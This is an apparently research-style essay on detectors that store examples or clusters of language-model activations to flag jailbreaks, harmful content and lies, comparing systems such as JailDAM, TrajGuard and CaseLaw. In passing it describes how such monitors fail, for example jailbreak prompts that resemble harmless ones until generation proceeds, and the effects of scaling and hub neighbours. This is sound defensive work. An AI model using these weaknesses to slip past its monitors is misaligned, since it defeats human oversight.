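In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) filled a detector's memory without collecting any attacks. They gave GPT-4o a list of prohibited kinds of content and had it write short descriptions of each, such as "phishing attempts" and "biometric leaks" for privacy violations. The detector is for models that accept both text and images, so it compares each input with the descriptions using CLIP, a separate model that represents text and images in a common space. The detector doesn't need access to the activations of the model it protects.

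The comparison produces a list of similarities, one for each concept. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learns to reproduce the lists from safe inputs. If it reproduces a new list badly, the detector treats the input as a possible attack. When an input resembles none of the concepts, the detector overwrites the least-used concept with a representation of what was new about the input.

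Each entry summarises a kind of harm, so this memory is closer to a set of prototypes than exemplars. As in the generalized context model, only relative similarity counts, because Nian and colleagues convert the similarities into shares that add up to 1. An input that scores 5 on each of three concepts therefore produces the same list as one that scores 1 on each. Training only on safe inputs creates another risk, because the autoencoder may also do badly at reproducing the list for an unusual but innocent input.

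### The comparison that is missing

The closest existing test looks for anomalies rather than labelled harm. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained their detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could flag the Bob-like cases among harder questions.

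One detector stored only the average and covariance of the trusted activations and measured Mahalanobis distance from that average. Another stored every trusted activation and computed the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a new case with how crowded it is around the case's neighbours. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.97, so storing every example seems to have added little information, although a correlation can be this high even if one detector always scores somewhat better. The performance of both also depended on the task. On Llama 3.1 8B, no detector averaged an AUROC of 0.8 or more on the non-arithmetic datasets.

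In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), linear probes trained on labelled data detected false answers with AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on held-out examples from four benchmarks. Small neural networks rarely did better by more than 0.01. This is indirect evidence that not many false answers were surrounded by true ones, because otherwise the networks could have drawn a curved boundary and gained more. But the held-out examples came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the results don't show how either kind of probe handles a new kind of falsehood. A neural network can also learn to ignore irrelevant directions, while a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed distance can't.

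Some detectors are less like exemplar or cluster models than their descriptions suggest. The "cluster probe" in *JailbreakLens* (2024) has one centre for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts, so it is an ordinary nearest-mean probe. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) describes hallucination detection by nearest neighbours, but the neighbours only show whether an answer makes a statement or declines to answer. The system counts an answer as a hallucination if it resembles a statement and is incorrect, and its correctness has to be established separately. *AlignTree* (2025) is closer to a hybrid of prototypes and exemplars. It combines scores along a refusal direction with scores from non-linear support vector machines, which normally keep only the training examples closest to the boundary.

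### Moderation by precedent

Online platforms have more experience with stored examples, though they compare embeddings of posts (lists of numbers from a separate model) instead of a chatbot's activations. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes a system that TikTok uses as a quick fix when a new harmful trend appears. *Class-RAG* (2024) retrieves similar safe and unsafe examples, each with an explanation, and passes them to a language model that decides.

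*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each new post with 40,000 stored posts, labelled for how far they stir up hostility between men and women. The system finds the 16 stored posts closest to the new one, and each that is close enough counts as a vote for its own label. Every stored post has its own threshold, so a post whose harm is only implied can count only when the new post is a near match. If none of the 16 is close enough, a person decides, which avoids the confident verdict that the generalized context model gave on the new kind of lie at (−4, −4).

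Lu and colleagues then changed the policy, which altered the labels of a fifth of their 50,000 posts. They updated the stored labels and changed nothing else in the system. The table gives precision (of the posts given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the posts that should have a label, the share that were given it), averaged over four levels of risk.

| Method | Precision, recall before the change | Precision, recall after the change |
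|---|---:|---:|
| Vote among stored cases | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5%, 78.6% | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

The vote's performance hardly dropped, but it used thousands of corrected labels. The size of the fine-tuned model's drop suggests that it kept its old labels. If so, the comparison shows the value of new labels more than the value of voting. Storing cases lets a detector use those labels immediately.

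Even before the change, the vote's lead may have come from the representation. A model trained on 100,000 annotated posts extracts each post's suspicious phrases, main claim and topic, and the system embeds those instead of the raw post. In a test with only two labels, the system caught 85% of unsafe posts with this step and 65% without it. A detector for deception would need an equivalent step that keeps what matters about a lie and removes its topic, and finding that step is most of the difficulty.

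Choosing examples that closely resemble the item under review can also make a detector worse. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) showed language models ten earlier violations for each label used by the social network Bluesky, along with ten safe posts. They chose the violations at random, by closeness to the average of the label's examples, or by closeness to the post under review. Most models did best with the examples near the average. With the examples near the post, they flagged too many posts, often as "rude".

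The uneven selection of examples weakens this result as evidence for prototypes. The violating examples were those most similar to the new post, while the safe ones came from a general collection. An innocent post about an insult would therefore appear beside ten insulting posts and no similar innocent ones. An exemplar detector also misjudges such posts when it has no similar innocent ones stored. The main test also contained only 27 unsafe posts among 1,000, and the models could use the examples in any way, so the result provides little evidence about whether adding up similarities works.

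### Counting clusters

Researchers studied clusters in activations before they used them for safety. In 2021 Yichu Zhou and Vivek Srikumar introduced DirectProbe, which counts the clusters each label needs. It starts with every example as its own cluster and merges nearby clusters that have the same label, unless the merged region would overlap one with a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a simple boundary may be enough to separate the labels.

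In the running example with the third kind of lie at (−4, −4), DirectProbe would merge the common lies with the rare ones, since the line between them doesn't pass through the honest replies. It would keep the third kind in a separate cluster, because adding it would form a triangle that encloses the honest replies at (0, 0). The lies therefore need two clusters. With few examples in thousands of dimensions, however, such enclosure is rare, so DirectProbe could produce one cluster per label even if the labels were assigned at random.

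In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted far larger mixtures without labels. They divided 100 million activations from each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a centre and ten directions in which its members mainly vary. Some clusters are narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others cover a theme such as film genres.

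Broad concepts often spanned several clusters. For example, happiness and surprise had separate clusters within a neighbouring group that covered emotions. Of 670 clusters that Shafran and colleagues examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. If harm is also spread across neighbouring clusters, a harm detector might need to label whole groups of them. But their main experiments involve subjects such as countries, languages and multiple-choice questions, and none tests deception or harm.

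One of those experiments, in which Shafran and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma's activations that control particular answers, suggests a problem for lie detection. For the continent, language or country of a place, the cluster centres alone did as well as the full description. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions inside the clusters. The difference between a true and a false statement in the same words could also be a small shift within a cluster. A detector that only identified an activation's cluster would miss that shift, but a separate linear probe inside each cluster might detect it.

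A detector can also be useful with far fewer clusters. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two Gaussian clusters, one fitted to 8,000 harmless instructions and the other to 10,000 malicious ones. Each has its own covariance, so the boundary between them is curved. As a model writes its answer, the detector measures how far the activations have moved from the harmless cluster towards the malicious one, averaged over eight tokens and eight layers. If this score stays high for three steps in a row, generation stops and a language model judges the text.

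Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts start out near harmless ones and move towards the malicious cluster only as the model generates its answer. On Llama-2-7B this took more than 37 tokens. A detector that stores prompts would therefore compare them when they are hardest to tell apart. The full system stopped 95% of attacks on average with a false alarm rate below 1.5%, but the judge contributed to both figures.

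### Neighbours in thousands of dimensions

When activations vary in many independent directions, the nearest stored example is not much closer than a typical one. Suppose a new activation and 10,000 stored ones vary independently, with a variance of 1 in every direction. In 10 dimensions, a typical stored activation is 4.4 units from the new one, and the nearest is about 1.4 units away. In 4,000 dimensions, the typical distance is 89.4 and the nearest is about 86, a difference of only 4%. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions. With 100 effective dimensions, the nearest example would be about a quarter closer than a typical one, which would make distance more useful to a detector.

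Some stored cases, which statisticians call hubs, also become neighbours of nearly every new case. With 1,000 directions, most activations are 44.7 units apart, but a stored activation that is unusually close to the overall average, by two standard deviations in squared distance, is typically 43.7 units from a new case. That difference is large because distances from a given stored activation vary by less than 1 unit from one new case to the next. If an annotator mislabels a hub as a lie, it can cause false alarms on many unrelated replies. Using a separate threshold for each stored case, as Lu and colleagues' system does, can limit the damage because hubs can be given stricter thresholds.

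A nearest-neighbour detector also depends on how the model scales its activations. Suppose a stored lie is at (1, 0), a stored honest reply is at (0, 2), and the new case is at (0, 0). The lie is nearer. If every first coordinate were three times as large, the honest reply would be nearer. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final activations by this kind of stretching, as well as by rotations and shifts. A linear probe can compensate by changing its weights, and Mahalanobis distance compensates because the covariance it uses stretches too. Ordinary distance does not compensate, so the nearest neighbours can change.

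### Duplicates, wrong labels and memorised answers

If 5% of stored labels are wrong, a detector that copies the nearest label is wrong 5% of the time, even where the classes are far apart. There, a majority vote among the 15 nearest examples would be wrong less than one time in a million if the labeling errors are independent. But the vote also misses rare kinds of lie, because a kind with only seven stored examples can't win a vote of 15, however close those examples are.

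The errors may not be independent either. If a library contains nine near-copies of one mislabelled post, they can outvote seven correct neighbours. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping stored cases distinct and the labels balanced. When a detector labels the cases it stores, a jailbreak stored as harmless makes the next one look harmless too. Leng and colleagues try to prevent this by first putting new cases in a short-term store that the detector doesn't search, then moving only new attacks and high-quality cases into the memory it does search.

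Flexible detectors can also score well by learning something other than the property they are meant to detect. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

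A similar check would suit a detector that stores examples of lies. A researcher could randomly assign a label to each question in the dataset, give all replies to that question the same label, and test the detector on new replies to the same questions. Replies to the same question tend to be close together, so a nearest-neighbour detector would probably do very well. If it did about as well with the real labels, its score would be weak evidence that it had detected lying. Linear probes can also memorise when there are few examples, but they have less capacity to do so.

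Lee and Kondor raise the same worry about rich probes and identify a middle course. The only limited families of probes that are preserved under every stretching and shifting are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and two Gaussian clusters with different covariances give a boundary of degree 2. On a task that required comparing two words in a sentence, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUROC. A detector can therefore benefit from a curved boundary without storing individual examples.

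### What a memory costs

The table is based on activations of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. The operation count is for one exact comparison at one layer, with one multiplication and one addition per number.

| What the detector keeps | Storage | Operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| One direction | 8 KB | 8,000 |
| 10,000 activations | 82 MB | 82 million |
| 8,000 clusters with ten directions each | 721 MB | 721 million |
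| Every token of 10,000 replies, 200 tokens each | 16 GB | 16 billion |

Storing 10,000 activations takes 10,000 times as much space as storing one direction, but neither is a serious burden. A model with 27 billion parameters performs roughly 54 billion operations per token, and comparing a token with 10,000 stored activations would add about 0.15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all the layers of such a model takes 377,000 operations per token, a negligible amount. The burden becomes serious when a detector stores individual tokens or covers every layer. A large mixture can also take more space than the examples it summarises.

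Language models that use the retrieved cases take far longer to run than the search. Leng and colleagues report that their agents add about ten seconds per prompt. Majumdar and colleagues found that an open-weight model was 6.5 times slower when given examples near the average than when given the written policy, and did no better.

### Adding, explaining and deleting cases

Suppose an operator discovers a new kind of lie. Storing one labelled case can be enough to catch similar lies, as in the running example, and it changes few other verdicts. Adding that case to an average barely changes the average. Retraining a logistic probe has a larger effect, but it can shift the scores of all inputs, so the operator has to check the threshold again.

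Retraining takes little data, though. According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a harm direction in each of 12 models. Storing examples therefore helps mainly in the first hours after an incident, when there may be only one or two to learn from.

With either design, updating the language model changes its activations, so the operator has to run all the stored texts through the new model to refill the memory or retrain the probe. The operator also has to keep reading the activations the same way. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that, at the same layer, the harm direction from a prompt's last token was nearly perpendicular to the one from the highest values over all its tokens, so activations stored one way would be of little use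 for judging activations read the other way.

A reviewer can also use a memory to see the cases behind an alarm. When 16 posts vote, those posts and their labels fully explain the result. In an exemplar model that sums similarity over all stored cases, the nearest case may explain very little. In the example with 4,000 dimensions and c = 1, the closest of 10,000 activations supplies about 0.2% of the total similarity. An operator could look up the nearest stored cases for a linear probe's alarm, but they would only illustrate it, since the probe never used them individually.

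Stored examples may contain private conversations, and removing the text doesn't necessarily protect privacy, because an activation can retain information about the words that produced it. A single-direction probe is easier to share safely, although whoever maintains it will usually want to keep the training data. If a user asks for a conversation to be deleted, the operator can immediately delete its entry from a set of stored examples. With a nearest-mean probe, the operator can remove the conversation's activation from the average if they still have it. A logistic probe has to be retrained without the conversation.
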